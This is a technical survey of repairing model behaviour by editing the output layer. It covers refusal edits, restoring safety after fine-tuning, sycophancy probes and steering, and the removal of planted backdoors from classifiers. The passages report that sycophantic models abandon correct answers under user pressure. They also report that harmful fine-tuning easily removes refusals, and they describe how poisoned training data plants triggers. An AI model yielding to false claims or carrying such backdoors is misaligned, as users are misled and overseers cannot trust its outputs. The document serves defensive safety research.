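The difficulty is making the model refuse only harmful requests. Suppose a base model begins its response with a refusal 2% of the time. To raise this to 98%, an edit must add about 7.8 to the log odds of refusal. Adding 7.8 to the refusing token's bias would do this, but the model would then also refuse to solve maths problems. If the edit instead changes the refusing token's row by Δu₁ and the alternative token's row by Δu₀, the log odds change by h·(Δu₁ − Δu₀). This change can be large for harmful requests and small for the rest only if the two kinds are linearly separable in h.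 The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that they are, at least when the harmless requests are maths problems and general-knowledge questions.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. People who write example refusals rarely begin by complying and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom opens any other way, so it gets little feedback on how to continue from other openings. Such a model may not recover if its answer starts harmfully. Adding training examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into refusals spread the effect to later tokens. Chen and colleagues did not test whether models with their edited output layers could recover from a harmful start. The frozen layers still hold whatever harmful knowledge the base model had.

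### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Further training can easily destroy a chat model's safety. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small dataset known to have this effect, and its harmful-response rate on AdvBench rose from zero to 0.96. They then added a correction extracted earlier from the original base and chat models, which reduced the rate to 0.08. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.466 to 0.456. Urial reduced the harmful-response rate only to 0.93 this time. Milder fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised the rate to 0.20, and a correction reduced it to 0.05.

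The correction that achieved 0.08 is not strictly an edit of the head. It takes the model's logits, ℓ = Wh, sets all but the k highest to zero, and applies a matrix T:

new logits = ℓ + T·topk(ℓ)

If the correction kept all the logits, the result would equal (W + TW)h, which is just another output layer. But the top k logits vary with the input, so parts of the correction switch on and off, much as units in an earlier layer do. The correction can therefore make changes that no single output layer could. The result shows that a correction at the end of the model can restore refusals, but editing W alone might not have worked as well.

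Chen and colleagues used logits because they expected fine-tuning to have changed what the coordinates of h mean. Using logits also lets models with the same vocabulary share a correction, even if their representations have different sizes. A correction extracted from the 7B models reduced the harmful-response rate of the 13B base model from 0.80 to zero and raised its maths accuracy from 0.066 to 0.168. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 0.23 to 0.55, as much as it did with the 13B model's own edited output layer.

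### Fewer dimensions than tokens

Editing the output layer can change token scores only in certain combinations. If each row of a matrix H is the representation h of one context, an edit ΔW to the output weights changes the logits by HΔWᵀ. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) points out that the rank of HΔWᵀ is at most the number of coordinates in h. In Llama-2-7B, the changes from any one edit therefore lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions across all possible contexts, although there are 32,000 tokens. This means an edit can't reproduce every possible set of score changes between a base model and a chat model.

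This limit matters less than it seems. Godey and Artzi prove that two coordinates are enough to give the most likely next token the right probability, however large the vocabulary. This works because the tokens' weight vectors can lie at different points on a circle. If h points towards one of them, that token gets the highest score, and lengthening h increases its lead.

But the proof relies on choosing a suitable h for each context, and in a final-layer edit the frozen layers have already fixed h. So safety edits are usually limited more by what h distinguishes than by the number of dimensions. One recent method works with eight or fewer dimensions.

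### Output layers that are also input layers

A language model first looks up a list of numbers for each input token, called the token's embedding. Some models save memory by using the same matrix for these embeddings and for the output layer, which is called weight tying. Editing the output layer of such a model also changes the input to the first layer, and therefore every h in the network, so the edit is also a representation change.

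Tying is common in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion weights tie the two matrices, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate. Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 also keep them separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the small and medium-sized models that tie them.

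A developer can avoid this by storing ΔW separately and applying it only at the output, but this gives up the memory saved by tying, which is greatest in small models. In Pythia-70M, which doesn't tie them, the input and output matrices contain 73% of the weights, compared with about 9% in Pythia-2.8B. Chen and colleagues may have edited a tied model. They don't say which generation of Qwen they used, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists its 3-billion-weight model as tied. Their formula adds ΔW only at the output, so the result should be a final-layer edit whether or not the model was tied.

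### Where ordinary alignment makes its changes

Ordinary alignment doesn't necessarily work through the output layer, even though an output layer can imitate a chat model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether statements, including ones with a "not", were true. Linear probes could read the truth of these statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models often answered wrongly. Post-training largely fixed the answers.

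Laubrock then combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of the other. The weights responsible for the improvement were in the middle layers. For another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, the relevant changes were in the early layers and made the answers worse on average.

As the hypothesis predicts, post-training seems to have been superficial in that it added little to what the models represented about the statements. But it was not superficial in where it acted, since it changed how the models used this information through layers far from the output. A new output layer might have fixed the same answers if the truth could still be read from the final h, though Laubrock did not try this.

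Li and Kim (2026) apply the idea to safety in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They argue that a model able to carry out harmful requests already has the relevant knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing them, and give it some standard ways to refuse. To look for this choice, they measured how far the representation of a harmful request was from that of the same request followed by the start of a refusal, and from that of the same request followed by the start of a compliant answer. In a model with safety training, the request alone was closer to the version with the refusal, and the difference between the two distances was large from the first layers onwards. In a model without safety training, the difference was smaller and built up over the first eight layers.

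### Does safety have its own subspace?

If safety occupied a few directions of its own in a model's weights or representations, developers could adjust it without affecting anything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in five open models with up to 7 billion weights (*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, 2025). They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version to find the directions in which the weights had changed most.

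These directions were important, but not specifically for safety. When the researchers trained the chat models on maths problems and kept only the part of the resulting change along these directions, the models improved more at maths than when they kept the part along randomly chosen directions. When they trained on harmful examples instead, keeping the change along the same directions made the models more harmful.

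Filtering a mixed update didn't work either. Training Qwen2.5-3B on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples raised its maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. An intermediate filter setting kept about a third of the maths improvement and two fifths of the added harm. The other filter settings had a similar trade-off.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the directions in which representations varied most for harmful and harmless prompts. The two sets of directions overlapped heavily, sometimes more than the directions for two different collections of harmful prompts did.

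This last result does not rule out a final-layer repair. Two groups of points can spread out in the same directions and still lie on opposite sides of a hyperplane. For example, suppose both groups vary widely along the same two coordinates, while a third is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. A head that uses only the third coordinate separates them perfectly. The experiment also used layers between 65% and 90% of the way through the network, not the final h.

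Other studies do find safety concentrated in small parts of a model. Li and Kim identified 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat as critical to safety. Removing these units raised the average rate of harmful responses in the tests from 10% to 66%, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4% of the units raised the harmful rate from 15.5% to 86.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. *SafeEvo* (2026) finds refusal circuits in base models before any alignment, and confines safety training to the neurons in those circuits.

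The findings are compatible to some extent, because a few units may be necessary for refusing even if the choice of what to refuse depends on the same components the model uses for everything else. The experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues cover only linear subspaces, and would miss a small set of important neurons if training changed other weights more. But their results are a good reason to measure how a safety edit affects ordinary performance, since a direction that affects safety may well affect other behaviour.

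### Tests on newer models

*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) edited the output layers of more recent chat models, including Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. These models have already had safety training, so the aim was to correct their remaining mistakes, such as refusing harmless requests, calling an external tool for a task they could do unaided, or giving in to a user's false claim.

For each kind of mistake, the researchers collected pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompt. They took the difference between the two representations in each pair, subtracted the average difference, and found up to eight directions in which the differences varied most. If these are the columns of V, the edited output layer is

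W′ = W(I − αVVᵀ)

where I is the matrix that leaves h unchanged. This is a projection of strength α, like those used on reward models, except that it changes the scores of every token in the vocabulary. All three models tie their weights, but He and colleagues never change the stored matrix, so the input embeddings stay the same.

They also used the edited output layer only for the first token of each answer and the original layer for the rest. The table compares this with preference training, which trained LoRA adapters throughout the network on the same pairs. Refusal accuracy counts both answering harmless requests and refusing unsafe ones, and tool accuracy counts both avoiding unnecessary calls and making necessary ones.

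| Behaviour | Model | Before | First-token edit | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Qwen3-4B | 60.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| Refusals | Gemma-3-4B | 65.7% | 70.3% | 80.0% |
| Refusals | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.1% | 86.9% | 79.7% |
| Tool use | Qwen3-4B | 57.0% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| Tool use | Gemma-3-4B | 52.0% | 54.9% | 54.0% |
| Tool use | Llama-3.2-3B | 63.2% | 67.0% | 61.6% |
| Resisting false claims | Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 47.1% | 53.0% |
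| Resisting false claims | Gemma-3-4B | 25.3% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Resisting false claims | Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7% | 49.4% | 61.0% |

The edit improved all nine results, and beat preference training in five of the six involving refusals or tools. A model's first token often determines whether it refuses or calls a tool. Preference training did better in all three tests of resisting false claims, where the model also has to produce the right fact later in its answer.

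The refusal results show whether an edit confuses harmless requests with harmful ones, which the experiments on Llama 2 did not. Qwen3-4B answered 72.2% of harmless requests after the edit, up from 57.3%. The accuracy figures imply that it still refused about 70% of unsafe requests, as before, and refusals of unsafe requests also hardly changed in the other two models. The edits mostly preserved general abilities, and in four of six checks on Qwen3-4B, scores on hard maths and science questions stayed within 1.1 points of the original. The other two checks were of the edit against false claims, which lowered the maths score by 5.2 points and raised the science score by 3.8.

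He and colleagues also found that reading a behaviour from h is easier than controlling it. A probe on the full h predicted with an AUC of 0.939 whether a task needed a tool. Even randomly chosen directions carried some of this information, but editing along them hardly changed what the model did. The edit corrected 57% of the original model's mistakes about tools when probes on both the full h and the chosen directions gave the right answer, and 37% when only the probe on the full h did. A good probe result therefore makes a repair more likely to work, but many mistakes remain. Similarly, probes can often read sycophancy from a chat model's representations, but this doesn't guarantee that an edit can correct it.

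Adding the same vector to every prompt's representation was even less effective. At the strengths He et al. tried on Qwen3-4B, adding one after the last transformer layer for the first token changed the logits for every prompt but did not change the wording of any answer. Methods that use such vectors usually add them in earlier layers and at every token.

These tests capped answers at 96 to 150 tokens, and the largest model had 14 billion weights. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of a safety edit to the output layer of a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The results on chat models may not carry over. A reasoning model's first token usually begins its reasoning, and the model may decide whether to comply hundreds of tokens later, so a refusal phrase at the start would have less influence. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*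 (2025) also suggests that reasoning ability is less superficial than the changes that alignment makes to chat models. If a model's safety depends on reasoning correctly about a request, a new output layer may do no better than it did with the bakery sum.

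## Sycophancy that a linear probe can read inside a chat model

Chat models often withdraw a correct answer when the user objects. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* defines sycophancy as this change from a correct answer to an incorrect one, and reports that linear probes can detect it almost perfectly from the model's internal representations. Because a probe and an output layer both compute weighted sums, this result suggests that a final-layer edit might help, although detecting the change does not identify which answer the model abandoned.

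The researchers tested two small chat models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, mainly on TruthfulQA questions. After each answer, the user replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answered again. Another language model graded both answers. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that became incorrect.

With Gemma-3, 31% of all answers stayed correct after the user expressed doubt, 21% went from correct to incorrect, 36% stayed incorrect and 11% went from incorrect to correct. The sycophancy rate, the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect, was therefore about 41%. A repair that only stopped the model from changing its answers would also lose the 11% that were corrected after the user's doubt.

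### What the probes detected

The researchers trained logistic probes, which predict the probability of sycophancy from w·h + b, on three kinds of internal activity. One was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Another was the output of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The third was the output of individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. (They are unrelated to the final layer, also called a head.)

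On held-out data from Gemma-3, the residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and the MLP probe reached 97.3% around layer 10. Only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. The 32 most informative heads attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the 32 least informative spread their attention more evenly across the conversation.

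These accuracies may partly reflect differences in wording. In the paper's example of a sycophantic reply, the model apologizes and says the user is right to question it, while in the matching non-sycophantic reply it politely repeats its answer. A probe could tell such replies apart by detecting the apology, without any information about which answer is correct.

### What steering changed

To test whether the probe directions affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's weights to the same activity while the model was running:

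h′ = h + ασ w/‖w‖

Here σ is a scale factor and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from sycophancy.

| Intervention | Sycophancy rate, Gemma-3 | Sycophancy rate, Llama-3.2 | Second answer correct, Gemma-3 | Second answer correct, Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
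| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Probe direction in MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% | 46.9% | 39.0% |

Steering worked best in the attention heads. The 99.6% probe read the residual stream, but steering there left Gemma-3's sycophancy rate unchanged. In Llama-3.2, steering the residual stream or the MLP did no better than adding random directions to the attention heads. Steering four MLP layers at once lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2's first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%. Steering several layers also often made the text incoherent or repetitive.

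The counts here are worked out from the percentages, which match a test set of 164 questions. Steering the attention heads of Llama-3.2 reduced harmful reversals from 44 of 85 correct answers to 21 of 84. The model still corrected 18 of its 80 wrong answers, compared with 20 of 79 before, so steering had not simply made it less likely to change its answers. This is a much better trade-off than removing the agreement direction in reward models. For Gemma-3, harmful reversals fell from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

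The benefit for Llama-3.2 was much smaller on other questions, and the results for Gemma-3 were mixed. On MMLU, the same intervention lowered the sycophancy rate from 52.0% to 44.4% for Gemma-3 and from 63.9% to 58.8% for Llama-3.2. On the science questions in ARC, the rate fell from 52.4% to 51.5% for Gemma-3 and from 53.4% to 46.7% for Llama-3.2. Telling Llama-3.2 to stay truthful worked about as well as the intervention on MMLU, with a sycophancy rate of 58.3%.

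### A fixed shift in token scores

None of these interventions is a final-layer edit. To see what such an edit could do with the same signal, suppose a probe finds a direction p in the final h that indicates giving in, and let g = p·h be the strength of the signal. An edit that uses only this signal changes the output weights from W to W − spᵀ, where s is a list with one number per token. The new scores are

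(W − spᵀ)h = Wh − g·s

The edit always subtracts the same pattern s, scaled by g. Subtracting it might lower the scores of words that begin an apology and raise the score of "Actually". Projecting out p is the special case s = αWp.

The right answer, however, varies from question to question. Suppose a user wrongly suggests B on two multiple-choice questions whose correct answers are A and D. If the final hidden state h indicates only that the model is giving in and is about to answer B, then h is the same for both questions, and any output layer gives them the same scores. Editing that layer can make B less likely, but it can't favour A on the first question and D on the second.

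The output layer can restore the right answer only if h also encodes that answer linearly. For example, if h had one set of coordinates for the correct option and another for the user's suggestion, a new output layer could give more weight to the correct option and less to the suggestion. On yes-or-no questions, if the model has wrongly given in, the right answer is the opposite of the one it gave. But a linear layer can't make that correction, because it requires multiplying the signal that the model has given in by the answer, as in the earlier agreement example.

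A fixed shift might still help indirectly. If it makes a reply start with "Actually" instead of an apology, the frozen layers may then repeat the original answer. This may partly explain why the first-token edits in *HeadEdit* made models better at resisting false claims.

Counting apologies would be a poor test of a repair, because an apology doesn't always come with a wrong answer. After steering, Gemma-3 still apologized when the user questioned its answer about dinosaurs, but it correctly repeated that T. rex lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus. In another steered reply, it replaced a partly correct description of painted Greek and Roman statues with the false claim that most were left whitish.

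### Why steering earlier can do more

An earlier intervention can also add the same vector every time, but the nonlinear layers after it can turn that vector into a different change for each question. Suppose c_k is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and u_k is 1 for the user's suggestion and 0 for the others. A later layer computes the score of option k as

a_k = ReLU(c_k − g) + ReLU(u_k + g − 1)

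where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When g = 1, the first term is always zero and the second equals u_k, so the user's suggestion wins. When g = 0, the second term is zero and the first equals c_k, so the correct option wins.

Subtracting 1 from g before this layer therefore restores the right answer to every question, but subtracting it afterwards does not change a_k. If the final h contains only g and the four values of a_k, no output layer can recover the correct answer from it.

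### Whether the right answer reaches the output layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for where chat models lose the right answer. When a user stated a wrong belief about an MMLU question, seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. They then used the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B, applying the model's output layer to the representations after each layer. A preference for the correct answer emerged at around layers 16 to 19 when the prompt left out the user's opinion, but no strong preference for it ever formed when the opinion was included.

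They also replaced the last layer's representation with the one from a run on the same question without the opinion, which reduced sycophancy by 36%. But this brings in the answer from another run, so it doesn't show that the sycophantic run's own h contained it. The logit lens is also limited because it uses only the existing output weights, and other weights might have decoded the answer.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, information about the user's opinion reached the last token of the prompt at around layer 12, and the model began to retrieve an answer at layer 17. Linear probes on the attention heads that retrieve the answer strongly detected the correct option when the user gave no opinion, but strongly detected a wrong option when the user suggested it. Disabling a small set of earlier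 heads, which carry the opinion, removed most of the sycophancy with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

When the user expressed doubt without suggesting an answer, as in the TruthfulQA experiment, only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same. Several of the others strongly encoded the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. If the suppression leaves a distinctive trace in the final h, such as an unusually low score for the correct answer, a new output layer might be able to use it. Training a probe for the correct answer on the final h from sycophantic replies would test this directly.

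### Information the model uses

A model uses decodable information only if changing that information changes the output. The TruthfulQA results show that a probe can decode information the model does not use. The residual-stream probe was almost perfect, but steering along its direction did not change Gemma-3's sycophancy rate.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found attention heads in twelve models that carry a signal that a statement is wrong, both when the model judges the statement in isolation and when a user presses the model to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The model evidently used the signal to resist false claims.

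Behaviour can also change a lot while the information a probe can decode barely changes. Pandey's training reduced sycophancy by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B, but probes still transferred between factual errors and sycophancy about as well as before, with the AUC changing by less than 0.05. A probe result therefore can't replace a test of the model's answers.

If the old output layer ignored a direction, a new one can still use the information in it, but removing that direction doesn't change the old model's output.

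### Control tasks

A probe can also score highly by memorizing its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's representations. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every distinct word had one random label wherever it appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label.

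The test is informative because each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears. A probe that memorizes these labels can apply them to familiar words in new text, so the effect of memorization can be measured. If every occurrence had its own random label, even a probe with a huge memory would fail on new text.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Difference (selectivity) |
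|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one is much better at memorizing. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the meaningless labels right. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The language model's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 compared with 26.0).

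*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but its control label never changes, so the best strategy for the control task is to memorize each word's label. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe can memorize, but not that it did so on the real task.

For sycophancy, a similar control could give each question a random label and test the probe on new conversations about the same questions. High accuracy would mean that the probe can recognize questions, which would not help an output layer on new questions.

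### What linear erasure guarantees

Concept erasure instead removes a property from h. One method is iterative nullspace projection, which Fein and colleagues used on reward models. The full procedure repeats until new classifiers detect the property no better than chance. Each round removes another direction, and possibly useful information with it.

*LEACE* does the job in one step. It rescales h so that it varies equally in all directions, projects out the part that varies with the property, and then undoes the rescaling:

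r(h) = h − S⁻¹PS(h − h̄)

Here S does the rescaling, P is the projection onto the part to be removed, and h̄ is the average h. For a property with two values, the edit removes at most one direction. It makes the smallest change to h, measured by average squared distance, of any edit of the form Mh + c that gives both groups the same average representation. Applying it immediately before the output layer is equivalent to changing W and b.

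The guarantee that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess applies to convex measures of error, such as the usual training losses, but not to accuracy or AUC. He and colleagues point out that a linear score can still rank the two groups differently after erasure.

For example, one coordinate might always be 0 in the first group, while in the second group it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds, but a random member of the second group still scores above a random member of the first 90% of the time. A nonlinear probe can separate the groups perfectly by squaring the coordinate.

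The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may recover a property that was linearly erased at an earlier layer. *LEACE* therefore includes a procedure that erases the property at every layer in turn. No nonlinear layers follow the final h. But after erasure there, the highest-scoring token can still differ between inputs with and without the property, because erasure only guarantees that the two groups' average scores match.

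Erasure can also make sycophancy worse. Pandey computed a "sycophancy direction" by subtracting the average representation of prompts where the user's opinion was correct from the average for prompts where it was wrong. Projecting this direction out of the residual stream raised Gemma-2-27B's rate of sycophantic agreement from 10.5% to 100%. The direction apparently carried the information that the user was wrong, which the model needed to disagree.

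### Separating the training data is weak evidence

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a linear classifier could make no errors on its own training data, across 28 layers and six datasets on topics such as sarcasm and hate speech. A separating hyperplane existed for at least 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer (90.5%). Some fitting runs did not fully converge, so the researchers treat the counts as a diagnostic, not an exact measurement.

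Accuracy on new examples was often much lower. For the Common dataset, the training data were separable at 24 of 28 layers, but carefully tuned probes averaged only 69% to 74% accuracy on test data across six models. When h has thousands of coordinates and there are only a few thousand examples, a hyperplane can often separate the examples even if their labels are arbitrary.

When the data are separable, training a probe without a penalty on large weights never converges, because larger weights keep reducing the training loss. Gao and colleagues therefore add a penalty and choose its strength on separate validation data. Tuning the penalty also made the probe's direction more stable. When they refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time, the median cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one.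 An edit based on an unstable direction would depend heavily on which examples the developer collected.

### Probes on new kinds of data

A probe that does well on held-out examples may still do poorly on a different kind of data. In one test in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), two truth probes were perfect on held-out examples in which the model had followed its instructions. On another kind of trial, with the same set used for both, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

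In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth probes transfer to sycophancy. They trained the probes on representations from the middle layers of Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish true statements from false ones. The five kinds of truth were definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. But when the model changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise, the probes' AUC was about 0.55, close to chance.

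A probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including sycophancy, did well on every kind. The necessary information was therefore linearly readable, but training on factual statements alone had not produced the right direction.

Chat training seems to make this transfer harder. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements detected sycophancy with an AUC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who fits a new output layer to make a chat model more truthful would therefore need training examples in which users press the model to agree.

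## Removing a planted backdoor from a classifier

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training data and usually giving those examples a label of the attacker's choice. The trained model outputs that label when an input contains the trigger and behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. Developers usually can't write their own examples to train against, as they can with sycophancy, because the attacker keeps the trigger secret.

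The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered. The attack success rate is the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's label when the trigger is present. A good repair brings this rate close to zero without lowering clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

### Five ways to retrain

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, compared retraining only the head with retraining more of the network. They planted backdoors in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then retrained the classifiers on clean images, equal in number to 2% of the training set, in five ways:

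- the head only;
- the whole network;
- the whole network, after replacing the head's weights with random ones;
- only the layers before the head, after replacing the head's weights with random ones and freezing them;
- feature shift tuning, which also starts from a random head and trains the whole network, but penalizes the new head for resembling the old one.

When at least 10% of the training data was poisoned, retraining only the head reduced attack success to below 5% for all four attacks tested and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Retraining the whole network also worked, but slightly less well on both measures.

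Retraining only the head did not help at lower poisoning rates. The table gives averages over the same four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| What they retrained | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 94.7% |
| Head only | 91% | 94.4% |
| Whole network | 74% | 92.6% |
| Whole network, starting with a random head | 53% | 93.6% |
| Earlier layers, under a fixed random head | 15% | 91.8% |
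| Feature shift tuning | 0.4% | 93.3% |

Feature shift tuning also worked at poisoning rates of 10% to 30%, where attack success never exceeded 3.4% and clean accuracy was 90% to 93%. The highest poisoning rate reported for the other two methods that replace the head is 5%. At that rate, the fixed random head had an average attack success of 15% and clean accuracy of 91.5%, compared with 46% and 93.4% for the trainable head.

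### Why clean data may not be enough

Attacks that poison more of the training data are easier to undo, which Min and colleagues explain by how the network represents the trigger. In their two-dimensional maps of h for one of the attacks, triggered images formed their own cluster at a 10% poisoning rate, but at 1% they were mixed in with genuine images of the attacker's target class. The researchers call this mixing entanglement.

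In a small example, a positive score means the target class. Genuine images of that class have h = (1, 0), and all other clean images have h = (−1, 0). The backdoored head has weights (1, 1).

If the network represents the trigger separately, a triggered image from the other class might have h = (−1, 3). The old head scores it at 2, which gives the attacker's label. A new head fitted to clean images, with a penalty on large weights, puts no weight on the second number. Its weights are (1, 0), so it scores the triggered image at −1, which gives the correct label.

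If the trigger is entangled with the target class, the same image might have h = (1, 0.2). The new head scores it at 1, the same as a genuine image of the target class. A head with weights (1, −6) would classify every image correctly, scoring this one at −0.2. But the second number in h is zero for every clean image, so clean data give no reason to choose that head.

Misleading cues are easier to correct than backdoors because balanced repair data contain counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land. Clean data contain no triggers, so a head that responds to the trigger makes no extra errors on them. A counterexample to the backdoor would be a triggered image with its correct label.

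The maps are weak evidence for this account because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts distances. The retraining results are stronger evidence. Starting retraining with a random head forces the representation to change, freezing that head forces it to change more, and attack success fell accordingly.

### Feature shift tuning

A fixed random head lowers clean accuracy because it can't adapt to the task. Feature shift tuning lets the head adapt but pushes it away from its old weights. It minimizes

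classification error + α(w·w_old), with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

where w contains all the new head's weights and w_old the backdoored head's. The second term is large when the two heads point in similar directions. Fixing the length of w matters because the new head could otherwise keep lowering this term by growing in the opposite direction, until it outweighed the classification error.

As the head moves, the earlier layers have to change how they represent clean images so that the new head still classifies them correctly. Nothing in the clean data makes the representations of triggered images change in the same way, which is probably why they end up apart from the target class. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with poisoning rates of at most 5%, attack success averaged 0.5% and clean accuracy fell by 1 point. As few as 50 clean images kept attack success below 2% overall.

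On a set of traffic signs, attack success was still 44% with the fixed random head and 67% with the trainable random head, compared with 0.4% for feature shift tuning. For a larger, pretrained network on 200 classes of photographs, all three methods brought average attack success below 2%, but feature shift tuning lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points. Another network ended in several linear layers, and the penalty worked poorly until the researchers applied it to all of them.

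### Malware classifiers

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on malware classifiers, where the attacker wants malware carrying the trigger to pass as harmless. The table gives attack success on Android apps after retraining on clean data equal in size to 10% of the training set.

| What they retrained | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
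| Head only | 98.7% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Whole network | 81.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole network, starting with a random head | 82.4% | 98.6% | 56.2% | 99.9% |
| Earlier layers, under a fixed random head | 70.4% | 97.1% | 0.03% | 56.1% |
| Feature shift tuning | 81.1% | 98.8% | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| PBP | 3.8% | 13.3% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

Retraining only the head failed again, and at the lowest poisoning rate it made the backdoor more effective. Feature shift tuning worked only at the two higher rates, so its success on photographs doesn't carry over reliably.

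PBP, the paper's own method, looks for the neurons most responsible for the backdoored model's unusual internal activity. It adds noise to all the weights and then fine-tunes the network, reversing the updates to those neurons in every other round. This changes the network's representations, and it lowered clean accuracy by just under 2 points.

On Windows programs, the five other methods all left attack success above 99%, while PBP reduced it to between 15% and 18%. But even a model trained only on clean data classified up to 90% of the triggered malware as harmless, because this trigger resembles features of harmless software. Most of the failure on Windows programs therefore comes from a general weakness of the classifier, which removing a backdoor would not be expected to fix.

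### Training the head on triggered examples

If clean data fail to remove the backdoor because they contain no triggers, training a new head on correctly labelled triggered examples might be enough. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*. They used language models that classify code, with 2% of the training data poisoned. The tasks included detecting defects and recognizing when two pieces of code do the same thing.

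The defender in this test doesn't know the trigger, so the method first reconstructs an approximate one from the model's behaviour. It then tunes only the last layer on 10% of the training data, adding the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of these examples and keeping their correct labels. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tuning without any triggers.

| Task and model | Attack success before | After tuning on clean data | After tuning with triggers included |
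|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | 100% | 98.8% | 0.2% |
| Defects, CodeT5 | 98.6% | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Defects, UniXcoder | 98.5% | 92.3% | 2.4% |
| Matching code, CodeBERT | 100% | 98.2% | 5.9% |
| Matching code, CodeT5 | 100% | 96.2% | 3.2% |
| Matching code, UniXcoder | 100% | 96.5% | 5.2% |

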